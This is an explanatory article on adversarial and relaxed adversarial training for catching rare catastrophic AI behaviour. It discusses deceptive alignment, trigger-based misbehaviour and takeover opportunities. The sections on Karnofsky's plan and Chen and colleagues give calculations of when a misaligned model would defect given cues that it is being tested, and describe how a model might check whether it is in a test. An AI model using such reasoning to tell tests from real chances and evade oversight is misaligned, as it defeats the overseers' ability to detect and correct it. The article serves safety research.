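# Exhaustive and relaxed adversarial training: searching for every input that makes an AI system misbehave

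## What adversarial training is and why the worst case matters

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning system more reliable by attacking it during training. An attacker searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, and the trainers then adjust the system until it behaves well on them. The method developed in image recognition. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a classifier that labels a sloth as a race car after changes to the photograph too small for a person to notice. AI safety researchers want to use the method for the harder task of removing behaviour so harmful that it should not happen even once.

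Adversarial training corrects only the failures that the search finds. Researchers do not know whether a search can be thorough enough that the failures it misses do not matter, or what a capable model would learn from a thorough but incomplete search.

### The training loop

The trainers first define which behaviour is unacceptable, meaning that it must never occur. The attacker, or adversary, which can be a person, a program or another model, then proposes an input, and the model responds. A judge, also human or machine, decides whether the response is unacceptable. If it is, the trainers update the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it responds differently, and the adversary tries again on the updated model. They stop when the adversary repeatedly fails to find an input that produces unacceptable behaviour.

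The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out an early version in two 2016 blog posts, one on red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) and one called *learning with catastrophes*. In his set-up, a model acts in an environment over many episodes, and each episode produces a transcript of what the model observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. A judge can mark any transcript as catastrophic, even an invented one, so training can begin before the model acts in the real world. Once the model is in use, there is no time to consult the judge. The judge should mark a transcript only if the model made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that we could fairly expect it to handle them.

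Before each real episode, the trainer runs the model in every possible environment. Whenever this produces a catastrophic transcript, the trainer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts over. Christiano points out that this process must end if the model is a competent learner, because the number of corrections cannot exceed the time it takes to learn a catastrophe-free way of acting, plus the number of episodes. The procedure is simple in principle, but the search is exponentially large.

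Adversarial training replaces that search with a game. A second model, the adversary, plays the part of the environment and earns +1 if the transcript is catastrophic and −1 if it is not. Before each real episode, the two models play until the adversary has lost a fixed number of games in a row. The hope is that the world will not produce a catastrophe that the adversary could not, and most of the disagreement about the method is over whether that hope is justified. Christiano himself saw serious problems with the approach and did not think it could work alone.

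Christiano assumes that some way of acting never leads to catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objected that none exists if the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, so either the environment needs limits or the judge has to assess the model's decisions. Christiano also assumes that the judge is competent. A powerful system might take a disastrous action that looks harmless to a person, so for such systems he wants the judge to be a team of humans and AI that is more capable than the model in training.

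### From altered images to any input at all

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the loop as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\,\max_{d\in A}\; L(w,\, x+d,\, y)\Big]$$

Here w stands for the model's weights, x for an input drawn from the data, y for its correct label, and 𝔼 for the average over all such pairs. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The adversary may add any change d from an allowed set A. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each input, the adversary finds the allowed change that raises the loss the most. Training then chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses over the data as small as possible. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) still starts from this formula.

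A model with a loss near zero on this objective would resist every attack in the allowed set. In practice nobody computes the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by starting from a random point near the original image, nudging every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back inside the allowed range, and repeating. They ran this from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and reached very similar losses every time. They took this as evidence that no attack using the same gradient information would do much better, though they granted that some isolated, much worse point might exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best classifier of handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy, while accuracy on small colour photographs was 46%.

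The allowed set in that work is tiny: no pixel may move by more than a small amount. A chatbot's users can type anything, and an AI agent may find itself in situations that resemble nothing in its training data. If the adversary may choose any input x from the whole space 𝒳, there is no longer a starting image to average over, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\; L(w, x)$$

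with L now measuring how unacceptable the judge finds the model's behaviour on x. One bad input anywhere is enough to spoil the score.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would submit a model that sorts pictures into birds and bicycles and may decline to answer. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any picture. A single confident mistake on a picture that all the human judges found unambiguous would break the defence, and the large prize would go to the first model to survive 90 days. To stop a model from winning by declining to answer, the organisers required it to classify 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. There was good reason to lift the limits on attackers, because a defence against small pixel changes gives no protection against an attacker who rotates the image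 slightly.

Lifting the limits on how much an input may be altered makes it harder to label. A slightly altered picture of a bird is still a picture of a bird, so the correct label is already known. But a person has to judge an arbitrary picture, and the search can go no faster than the judging. Researchers have also used the term "unrestricted" loosely, as *SCOOTER* (2025) points out. For images, *SCOOTER* defines it as an altered version of an existing picture that people still place in its original class but the model does not. That definition leaves out inputs made from scratch, which matter most for language models and agents.

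What counts as a failure also changes with the type of input. In image work, any wrong label within the small allowed region is a failure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) instead chose one kind of behaviour, a story continuation that introduces an injury, and tried to prevent it on every input.

### Why good average performance is not enough

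Ziegler and colleagues distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where a single failure can be catastrophic. Ordinary machine learning suits low-stakes settings. Trainers measure average performance on a random sample of cases, and if the sample resembles the cases that come up in use, average performance in use will be similar.

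Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Testers need at least a million trials to be confident that a system fails less than once in a million. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive about 100 million test miles to know whether the car was worth releasing. In the paper's simulations, a humanoid figure trained to stand for 300,000 episodes fell about once in every 110,000 episodes of random testing. An adversary that predicted from experience which starting positions were dangerous typically needed 33 episodes to find a fall.

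That is a large gain, but as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble the failures of its earlier, clumsier versions. The adversary learned from those versions because the finished agent fell too rarely to provide enough examples.

Conditions also change between training and use. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger considers rewarding the model for good conduct, and observes that this guarantees good conduct only on average and only while the inputs come from the same distribution. In practice, they rarely do. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists two reasons among the gaps in adversarial training: users try things that no tester thought of, and some may search for harmful behaviour with more resources than the developer spent. Simple inputs can cause failures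 too. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that matched people at navigating mazes on average but failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones, which random sampling almost never produced.

A developer who notices a mistake can retrain the model to lower its error rate, but that is too late if the mistake is irrecoverable. In the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the host, Daniel Filan, that a very intelligent system with some influence over the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions.

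### Failures that must never occur

Demanding that a model be perfect on every input would be hopeless, so in early 2018 Christiano proposed a narrower goal. By then he listed adversarial training alongside verification, which seeks a proof that no input leads to bad behaviour, and transparency, which examines the model's internal computation. He accepted that an adversary would probably always miss some failures, and he suggested making its job easier, for instance by letting it control part of that internal computation.

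Christiano also distinguished two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, the model meets a situation it cannot handle and acts erratically or becomes somewhat useful to an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the model stays competent but applies its abilities to a goal that nobody intended. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, though some are dangerous. Malign failures worried him more because they consistently work against human interests, and he thought they might be avoidable. The distinction can blur when a system guesses a person's preferences slightly wrong and then searches very hard for the plan that best satisfies that guess. The initial error is benign, but the results may look malign. Christiano hoped that building systems to accept correction would make the distinction clearer, but he called that hope highly speculative.

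The judge still needs a standard for what to mark. Christiano's standard is "acceptable" behaviour, which he defines by two conditions that Hubinger quotes in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. First, we should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour at all times should not make a hard task much harder. The standard therefore has to forbid enough to meet the first condition without forbidding every mistake, which would violate the second. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest, while deceiving the trainers would be a natural thing to forbid. All work built on this idea depends on the assumption that some standard can satisfy both conditions for a very capable system.

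### Models that can tell they are in training

Unlike faults in ordinary software, a capable model's faults might depend on whether anyone is looking for them. Training scores what a model does, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp and nothing else does. A model that aims to press the button and a model that aims to light the lamp would act identically there, so they would get the same score.

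Three terms describe how this could defeat a search. *Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train it and what situation it is in, and models can have more or less of it. *Deceptive alignment* is when a model with malign aims pretends to be benign during training, so that training does not change those aims and it can act on them later. A model is *playing the training game* when it behaves well only because, and only where, good behaviour earns reward. A deceptively aligned model does this to serve a later goal, but a model could also do it for the reward alone. Better judging does not solve the problem because, as Ziegler told Filan, a system could play the training game perfectly under a flawless reward signal and still fail afterwards.

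The adversary therefore has to find inputs that the model takes for a real opportunity to misbehave, one in which the misbehaviour would succeed and go uncorrected.

### What an exhaustive search would have to cover

People who argue over whether the search can be exhaustive sometimes mean different things by "exhaustive". It could mean trying every possible input, which is infeasible for any interesting system. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, for example, allows about 10^4,699 different texts a thousand fragments long. Kohli and colleagues make the same point about changes to a single image, and add that no amount of testing provides a formal guarantee.

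In a weaker sense, a search is effectively exhaustive if it leaves no failure on any input that the system is at all likely to meet in use. This would be enough for most practical purposes, but the adversary would have to anticipate what the world will contain, including things that nobody can yet produce, such as the solution to an unsolved puzzle.

A search can also be exhaustive in the sense that it covers every condition the model can recognise. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input appears to come from a later year. The adversary needs texts with later dates that the model accepts as genuine, but not every text that year will bring. It also needs convincing versions of any other sign the model might use to tell a real opportunity to misbehave from a test. Such a search might be far smaller than a search through likely inputs, but it might also be harder, because the adversary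 would have to know what the model attends to.

Nobody proposes to try every input, so the dispute is about likely inputs and recognisable conditions. The most hopeful view is that after a very wide search, a model would treat any apparent chance to misbehave as a possible test, because so many earlier ones were tests. Others think that concrete inputs will always fall short, and that strong assurance can come only from relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary may describe or simulate a situation that it cannot produce. The most pessimistic view is that any finite search trains a model to hold off misbehaving until it meets an opportunity that the search could not have staged.

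## The case for searching as widely as possible

In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that a wide enough search for failures might protect people even from a model with bad aims. He imagined a company called Magma that expects to be able to build, within a year, AI powerful enough to transform the world. Magma has between six months and two years to make its systems safer before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. It trains them on many kinds of task, and people, helped by automated checks, reward whatever looks to them like good behaviour.

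Once in use, such a system may have many opportunities that it never had in training to seize resources and disempower people. A system that pursues reward or any other goal could behave well until one of these opportunities arises. Magma therefore needs the system to be very reliable in situations that Magma cannot sample. Karnofsky proposed that Magma search for inputs that imitate the important features of those situations and penalise any unintended behaviour that results.

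### What the search could teach a model

The most direct benefit would be to expose and train away unintended objectives that ordinary training cases do not reveal. For example, disconnecting the lamp would expose the objective of the button-pressing model that Hubinger and colleagues imagined.

A wide search would also teach the model in detail which kinds of behaviour are likely to bring a large penalty. This is useful but offers less assurance, because a model can predict exactly what its trainers will penalise without having any aversion to the behaviour itself.

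Karnofsky's third effect applies to a model that still has bad aims when training ends. If the adversary has staged enough tempting situations, the model may come to expect that any apparent opportunity to gain by misbehaving is fake. When a real opportunity to disempower people arrives, the model cannot be confident that it is real.

All of this depends on a judge that knows what to penalise. Karnofsky wanted Magma to pick out types of behaviour that are never wanted, so that it could aim for very high reliability in avoiding them:

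- Dishonesty, which includes any behaviour that leaves a supervisor with a false picture, such as an argument that convinces most people but is wrong.
- Resisting correction, meaning actions that could make it harder for a supervisor to alter the system or shut it down.
- Steps towards disempowering people, such as exploiting security holes, getting into sensitive resources or coordinating with other AI systems in unexpected ways.

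As an extreme test of the last kind, Magma might let a system take complete control of its own reward signal for a substantial period, and train it not to do so. Karnofsky also added a catch-all for actions that would normally earn a high reward but that the trainers know are wrong, perhaps because an expert examined them or because the trainers designed the situation to mislead. The list is one way to specify Christiano's standard of acceptable behaviour, though the catch-all works only where the judge knows more than it usually would.

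As in the work on images, the adversary can follow small changes that make bad behaviour more likely, long before the model fails, so it would not have to invent every input. Other AI systems could do much of this work, and their success is easy to check because an input either produces the behaviour or does not. Karnofsky saw no natural limit to the effort a company could put into finding ever more exotic inputs.

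Karnofsky gave an example of how far this might go. After ordinary training, Magma finds and trains out bad behaviour in what it estimates to be about 1% of the cases met in training. It then does the same for roughly the worst 1% of the cases it found in that round, and continues for five rounds in total. In a sense it has dealt with the worst 0.01⁵ of behaviour, or one part in ten billion. But he did not think the risk of catastrophe in use would necessarily be that low, because the real world would bring situations and opportunities that had not come up even in the search. The figure measures how rare a case is in training, where a chance to take over a data centre might never occur.

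### When an apparent opportunity is worth taking

Karnofsky hoped that experiments might one day let developers say that a system is safe as long as it is no more than X% confident that an apparent takeover opportunity is real. He put no numbers on how much a model might distrust such opportunities, but a short calculation shows what X would depend on.

Suppose the model gains G if it misbehaves and succeeds, loses L if it misbehaves and the trainers catch it, and gets nothing if it holds back. Let p be the probability it assigns to the opportunity being real. Misbehaving has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

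$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If success is worth 50 times what the penalty costs, so that G = 50L, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

The model's estimate of p depends partly on how common real opportunities are compared with tests. It also depends on cues, meaning details that turn up more often in one than in the other, such as the date on a file or a password left in a suspiciously convenient place. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the opportunity is real are

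$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\text{real opportunities}}{\text{tests}} \times K$$

where K is how many times likelier the observed cues are in a real opportunity than in a test.

With one real opportunity for every 10,000 tests, if K is 100, the odds are 1 to 100, so p is about 1% and the model holds back. If K is 1,000, the odds are 1 to 10, so p is about 9% and the model acts. The model switches from holding back to acting at K = 200.

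Together, the two formulas imply that the model acts when K times the ratio of real opportunities to tests is greater than L/G. The adversary can therefore keep the model uncertain in two ways. It could run more tests, which for cues with a K of 1,000 means more than 50,000 tests for every real opportunity. Or it could lower K by making the tests more realistic, and cutting K to a tenth has the same effect as running ten times as many tests. However, if a real opportunity has a feature that no test ever shows, K is infinite and no number of tests is enough.

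The threshold also falls towards zero as G grows. If success is worth a million times the penalty, the threshold is about one in a million, and a model that estimates one real opportunity per 10,000 tests would act even without cues. It would also misbehave in tests, so the search would expose it. But uncertainty about whether it was being tested would not restrain it, so preventing misbehaviour would depend on whether the trainers' corrections changed its goals. A model that acts only on strong cues is harder to find, because it passes the tests it can recognise.

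Trainers could try to raise L instead. Karnofsky suggested especially large penalties for the kinds of bad behaviour that are hardest to detect. But judges make mistakes, and large penalties magnify the effects. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, and the penalty is a thousand times the usual reward, harmless actions earn the model nothing on average, so training does little to encourage useful behaviour.

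The calculation assumes that the model weighs outcomes this way, but a model that acts on learned habits might not compare G with L at all. It also assumes that the model loses something it cares about if it is caught. Karnofsky distinguished an AI that wants to control many paperclips itself from one that wants the world to contain many paperclips. The second might give up nearly all its reward, and even accept being shut down, if it expected a later world to suit its goal better. L may be small for such a model, because a successor with the same goal could still succeed.

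### Recognising that training is over

Karnofsky said he was very uncertain how much adversarial training would help. He worried that even if Magma did an enormous amount of it with ordinary inputs, a capable model with enough situational awareness would realise that the misbehaviour its trainers had penalised was part of a training exercise, and that it could get away with the same behaviour now that it was in use. In the calculation, knowing that training has ended is a cue with a very large K, which can outweigh a long history of tests.

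He would be much less worried if Magma also had advanced relaxed adversarial training that could very closely simulate a real opportunity to disempower people. He would then fear the same failure only from vastly superintelligent systems. He thought the search, at its most effective, could find essentially every input that causes unintended behaviour. Models would then almost never be confident that an opportunity was real, or would simply have learned a reliable habit of avoiding such behaviour. The search might even compensate for cases in which trainers had mistakenly rewarded manipulation. But he expected none of his measures, including this one, to work if models could consistently and fully infer what was going on.

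If only uncertainty holds a model back, the model is also safe only while that uncertainty lasts. Karnofsky treated this as a temporary balance between AI systems and their supervisors. He hoped that systems kept in check this way would help build others that posed no threat of disempowering people, but each more capable generation would bring a new risk that the balance would fail. He had little sympathy for estimates that put the chance of an AI takeover in his scenario below 10% or above 90%. In his later essay *Success without dignity*, he was still unsure, finding it plausible both that aligning roughly human-level systems would be easy and that it would be extremely hard.

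### Tests that the model cannot tell apart

An AI's uncertainty about whether a situation is real can also work without any penalty. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) presents a formal model in which a developer does not know whether its AI is aligned. The developer can run the AI through N tests that look exactly like the real task, wiping its memory after each one, and then deploys it only if it behaved well every time.

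In this model a misaligned AI gains R if it misbehaves in the real task and loses 1 if it has to behave well there. Nothing it does in a test matters to it, except that one bad action rules out deployment. As it cannot tell the episodes apart, it has to use the same probability q of behaving well in all of them. Its expected payoff is

$$q^{N}\,\big[R-(R+1)\,q\big]$$

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the bracket is what deployment is then worth. If the AI always behaves well it will certainly be released, but only to do a job it dislikes. If it never behaves well, it will never be released. Its best choice lies in between:

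$$q = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}$$

So a misaligned AI must run some risk of exposing itself, and the risk adds up over many tests. With R = 50, the formula gives it a 32% chance of passing 10 tests, a 5% chance of passing 100 and about a 0.1% chance of passing 300. These chances also depend on the stakes. With R at a million, the AI still has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, and the developer would need several million tests to bring that down to 0.1%. An AI that passes them all will still behave well in the real task with probability q, so the uncertainty helps expose the AI and also makes it less likely to misbehave if it isn't caught.

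Chen and colleagues also considered an AI that sees cues about whether it is being tested. However informative the cues are, enough tests will still detect a misaligned AI almost surely, provided that every cue it might see appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. After at least one of the possible cues, the AI has to misbehave with a probability of at least 1/(R + 1), or deployment would not be worth having. With R = 50 that is only about 2%, but the cue will keep appearing in tests, and the AI will eventually misbehave in one of them. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which K can be overcome only if it is finite. But if the cue appears in only one test in 10,000, the developer will need tens of thousands of tests to see it even a few times.

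Wiping the AI's memory between tests matters a good deal. If the AI remembers earlier tests, the developer can get similar results by randomising the number of tests, but only if the developer is bound to follow the schedule. If the developer is free to reconsider, testing achieves nothing, because the AI will misbehave once it knows that the tests must be over, and the developer can foresee this.

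Chen and colleagues assume that the developer can imitate the real task convincingly and judge perfectly whether the AI did it well. They think both assumptions may be doubtful for work that involves long-term planning, which is often the most valuable kind. They also leave out retraining. In their model, the developer refuses to deploy an AI that fails, whereas in adversarial training the developer corrects the AI and continues training it. Their results therefore support wide testing to find out whether an AI is misaligned, but they don't show what happens when trainers correct a misaligned AI after every failure.

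### Making bad motives hard to keep

Carl Shulman, whose conversations with Karnofsky informed the plan, took up that question in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He asked whether a model could keep exploitative motives through training. Someone who secretly worked for a foreign government and was watched every second of the day would have to keep inventing a consistent false story about their motives, instead of just remembering the truth, and a single slip could give them away. A model in training is worse off, because each slip changes its weights.

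Shulman compared this with human evolution. It is hard to exploit others without ever damaging one's reputation, so the easiest way to seem trustworthy was, to some extent, to be trustworthy. He thought constructed temptations, together with attempts to read a model's internal states, could put much stronger pressure on an AI. Any rare situation that brought out bad behaviour would push the model towards motives that handled it better. If he is right, the search could produce the reliable avoidance that Karnofsky hoped for, regardless of how likely the model thought it was to get away with something.

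The comparison supports only a limited conclusion, because people still exploit each other when they expect to get away with it. Shulman claimed only that the pressure had made people nice some of the time when nobody was watching. The show's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a person who got an electric shock whenever a lie detector went off might become a better liar. Shulman replied that polygraphs pick up physical signs that people can learn to control. He expected training to push a model hard towards revealing its hostile intentions if the model earned a higher rating for helping to set up the experiments that would expose them.

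In *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, Shulman granted that an AI that always knew exactly when people would catch it might get through training by being honest only in those cases. He expected this to be much harder for systems that could not reliably tell when they would be caught. He added that if the worst motives developed late in training, developers might by then have AI help in designing better tests.

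Shulman also described how a model might check for an elaborate test by looking for inconsistencies in the information it received, much as a computer uses a checksum to detect a corrupted file. Developers could ask the model what it would look for, then try to make it believe that the checks had passed. This goes beyond searching ordinary inputs and uses the relaxed methods that Karnofsky found more reassuring.

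### Objections to the plan

In *Response to Holden's alignment plan* (2022), Alex Flint objected that Karnofsky's tools too closely resemble those people already use to run institutions. Organisations try to understand what motivates their staff, limit what employees may do and have departments check one another. Yet Flint thought that human institutions as a whole are raising the risk to humanity's survival each year. He believed this kind of approach could work with the right tools, but that it first needed a theory of what makes a system trustworthy.

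The comparison is weaker for adversarial training than for the rest of the plan. Flint offered human counterparts for reading a system's internal states, limiting its abilities and setting systems to check each other, but none for the search itself. An employer cannot copy an employee, give the copy 10,000 staged chances to embezzle and wipe its memory after each one. Flint's call for a theory does apply to the search, because a model can pass many tests without anyone knowing why it behaved well. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict what the model will do in situations unlike the tests.

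Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more specific difficulty in an exchange with Karnofsky that began in late 2022. According to Karnofsky's write-up, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, the two agreed that if developers push AI systems towards ever more creative achievements and reward them mainly for results, the systems will probably learn to avoid actions that look dangerous to their overseers, in situations where the overseers can penalise those actions, rather than dangerous actions as such.

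Soares went further, arguing that a robust aversion to dangerous actions is much harder to learn than general habits of pursuing goals, such as gathering resources and removing obstacles. When those habits go wrong in an unfamiliar situation, the lack of progress leads the system to adjust. A faulty aversion gets no similar correction, because what to avoid depends on human values rather than general facts about how to get things done. Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI to do important research would be dangerous for reasons like these. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely, at least for some training methods.

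The training process they discussed relied on imitating a human researcher and included no adversarial search. Adversarial training could provide some of the correction that Soares thought was missing, because it would penalise the faulty aversion wherever it appeared, but only in situations the adversary could stage.

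## The case for searching over descriptions instead of concrete inputs

Testing with concrete inputs cannot expose a model that misbehaves only when it sees something its trainers cannot produce. Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published for a public factoring contest. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published and that no known method can find on existing computers. But anyone who had the primes could check them instantly by multiplying them together.

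Christiano imagined a model that behaves badly when its input contains the solution to a puzzle of this kind, and behaves well otherwise. An adversary might understand this model perfectly and still be unable to make it misbehave, because it would first have to factor the number. After enough failed attempts, the trainers would stop and deploy the model. If somebody later published the factors, the model would detect them and start to misbehave. Christiano called the example silly, but it shows that trainers could know exactly what is wrong with a model and still have no input they could use to correct it.

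### Conditions that are easier to check than to create

Hubinger generalised the example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A deceptive model can tie its misbehaviour to any condition that is easier for it to check than for the adversary to create. A digital signature is one such condition, since anyone can check it but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. A later date is a weaker example, since an adversary can fake the date but cannot write that year's real news.

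Sometimes nobody knows whether an input that would make a model misbehave exists. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and it is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Cryptographers expect that some text gives a string of zeros under the hash function SHA-512, but nobody has found one or proved that there is one. A model that misbehaved only when given such a text would probably never misbehave, so the dangerous triggers are those that trainers cannot produce but that will eventually occur in the world.

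RSA-2048 still fits that description. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had broken it, but The Straits Times reported in *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* that no laboratory had claimed this. 路老闆 (2026) found no announcement of a break from any government, company or research team, according to the Chinese-language article *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？*, dated 5 December.

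Other numbers from the contest have been factored. In September an engineer at Anthropic used Claude, the company's AI model, to help factor an 896-bit number (a bit is a binary digit), which The Straits Times says took about ten days and thousands of chips. Earlier that month Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, had factored an 862-bit number at an estimated cost of $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). AI agents helped Lu speed up the software, but the algorithm was old, and the work it requires rises steeply with the size of the number. Factoring RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, by the standard formula for the algorithm's running time.

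A large enough quantum computer could find the factors much faster. No such machine exists, but according to 路老闆, estimates of the required size have fallen from 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in 2019 to under a million in 2025. A trainer therefore cannot find the factors today, but they may well appear one day.

Karnofsky's 2022 plan gave a different example of an input Magma could not create: a prompt that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had developed with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*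 (2026). The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which both support work in Lean, certified it a day later. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the right one, and separate programs had checked the proof itself, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A model that finished training in the summer of 2026 could in principle have had this trigger, and no adversary at the time could have set it off. The proof was public by the end of November. But few prompts will begin with 17 million lines of code. A model would be more likely to react to news of a proof, which an adversary could have faked years ago. The adversary would have failed only against a model that checked the proof, perhaps by running a proof checker itself. How hard a trigger is to set off therefore depends on both its subject and how carefully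 the model checks it.

### Letting the adversary describe an input

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which lets the adversary describe an input that it cannot write. This description is called a pseudo-input. For the model in Christiano's example, it could be "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The judge then decides whether the model would behave unacceptably on a text that fits the description. Nobody can run the model on such a text, so the judge has to rely on what it can learn about the model. If the judge expects unacceptable behaviour, the trainers penalise the model as though it had misbehaved.

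*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes two requirements that Christiano set for pseudo-inputs:

- It must still be "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
- If the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

Meeting both requirements is hard. An adversary limited to a few kinds of description will miss failures, but no model can pass if the adversary may use any description at all. Christiano would therefore allow "an input that contains X" but not "a set of inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". The second description assumes the failure that the adversary is supposed to find, so it would count against a safe model as much as a dangerous one.

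Christiano also suggested other ways to help the adversary. Trainers could count it as a failure if the model's reasoning merely looks likely to lead to catastrophe in other circumstances. They could also simplify the model's observations to make them easier to fake. For example, a short summary of the news is easier to forge than every newspaper. An adversary that controls part of the model's internal computation could also make the model compute as if it had found the factors.

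### Verification as a stronger adversary

Christiano saw a close relation between attacking a model and proving that no input makes it behave badly. The most direct proof that an adversary must fail would list every possible input and show that the model behaves well on each, but the list would be exponentially long. A verifier gets a shorter proof by showing that the model withstands an imaginary adversary with more moves than any real one has, because any real adversary must then fail too.

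A toy network shows how this works. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, copies it into two internal units, and outputs the first unit minus the second, so the output is always 0. Any output above 0.5 counts as a failure. A simple verifier tracks only the range of each unit, so it cannot rule out the first unit being 1 while the second is 0, which would give an output of 1. In effect, it lets the adversary set the two units separately, which no real input can do. The check is quick because it involves two ranges instead of infinitely many inputs, but it raises a false alarm.

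Trainers can often remove a false alarm by changing the model. Here they could make the output ignore both units, so that the network passes the check without behaving any differently. This is a version of Christiano's first requirement, which allows the imaginary adversary to be stronger than a real one as long as a good model can still beat it without much extra effort.

Other proof methods give the adversary different extra options. In first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, the adversary wins if an attack exists in any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, even if that structure corresponds to nothing real.

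Verification also requires an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "the model never deceives its supervisors". Christiano hoped to avoid needing one. Trainers would start with a judge that can recognise a catastrophe in an ordinary transcript, extend it to inputs that the adversary only describes, and train the model until the adversary could no longer find a catastrophe. This would provide statistical evidence instead of a proof.

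A commenter doubted that trainers could extend a resource-intensive judge's verdicts to every possible input, and expected a worst-case guarantee to need many times more verdicts than ordinary training. Someone replied that it might need only slightly more if acceptable behaviour is easy to achieve, so that every model has an acceptable one close by, and the task takes up almost all of the model's capacity. The commenter agreed that this was possible. Christiano's second condition for acceptable behaviour, that it should not make a hard task much harder, is a similar assumption.

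### Hubinger's penalty

Hubinger first wrote relaxed adversarial training with a judge that answers only yes or no. He then replaced the verdict with probabilities, because a failure that is likely to happen in use matters more than one that is barely possible. His starting point was an approximation for the chance that the model behaves unacceptably in use:

$$P\big(C(M,x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\;\approx\;\max_{\alpha\in X_{\text{pseudo}}}\;P\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy}\big)$$

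The symbols have the following meanings:

- M is the model and x is an input. The expression x ∼ deploy means that x comes from the inputs the model will meet in use.
- C(M, x) is the statement that M behaves unacceptably on x.
- α is a pseudo-input, which Hubinger treats as a condition that is true of some inputs and false of others. X with the subscript "pseudo" is the set of pseudo-inputs that the adversary may choose from.
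- P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given that".

The first factor on the right is the chance that an input the model receives in use fits the description. The second is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably on an input that fits. The adversary looks for the description that maximizes the product of the two, and that product is the penalty.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so Hubinger would get them from an amplified version of the model, written Amp(M). This is the model with extra help, for instance a person who can consult it while working through a question. Amp(M) acts as the adversary when the trainers ask it for a description on which M is particularly likely to misbehave. The same amplified model also acts as an estimator of the two probabilities. With Adv(M) for the description it chooses and P with the subscript M for its estimates, the penalty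 is

$$L_M = P_M\big(\text{Adv}(M)(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid \text{Adv}(M)(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy}\big)$$

A mathematical statement is either true or false whatever happens, so it is not obvious how to assign it a probability. Hubinger's solution was to have Amp(M) estimate the probability of A given B by pricing a bet. Amp(M) outputs the price at which it would break even on a contract that pays $1 if A and B are both true and refunds the price if B is false.

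He also gave a version that covers all the inputs the model receives while in use, which suits rare events better. Suppose Amp(M) assigns a 10% chance to the factors of RSA-2048 appearing in those inputs, and a 90% chance to the model behaving unacceptably if they do. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, even though nobody has factored the number. If training lowers the second probability to 1%, the penalty drops to 0.001.

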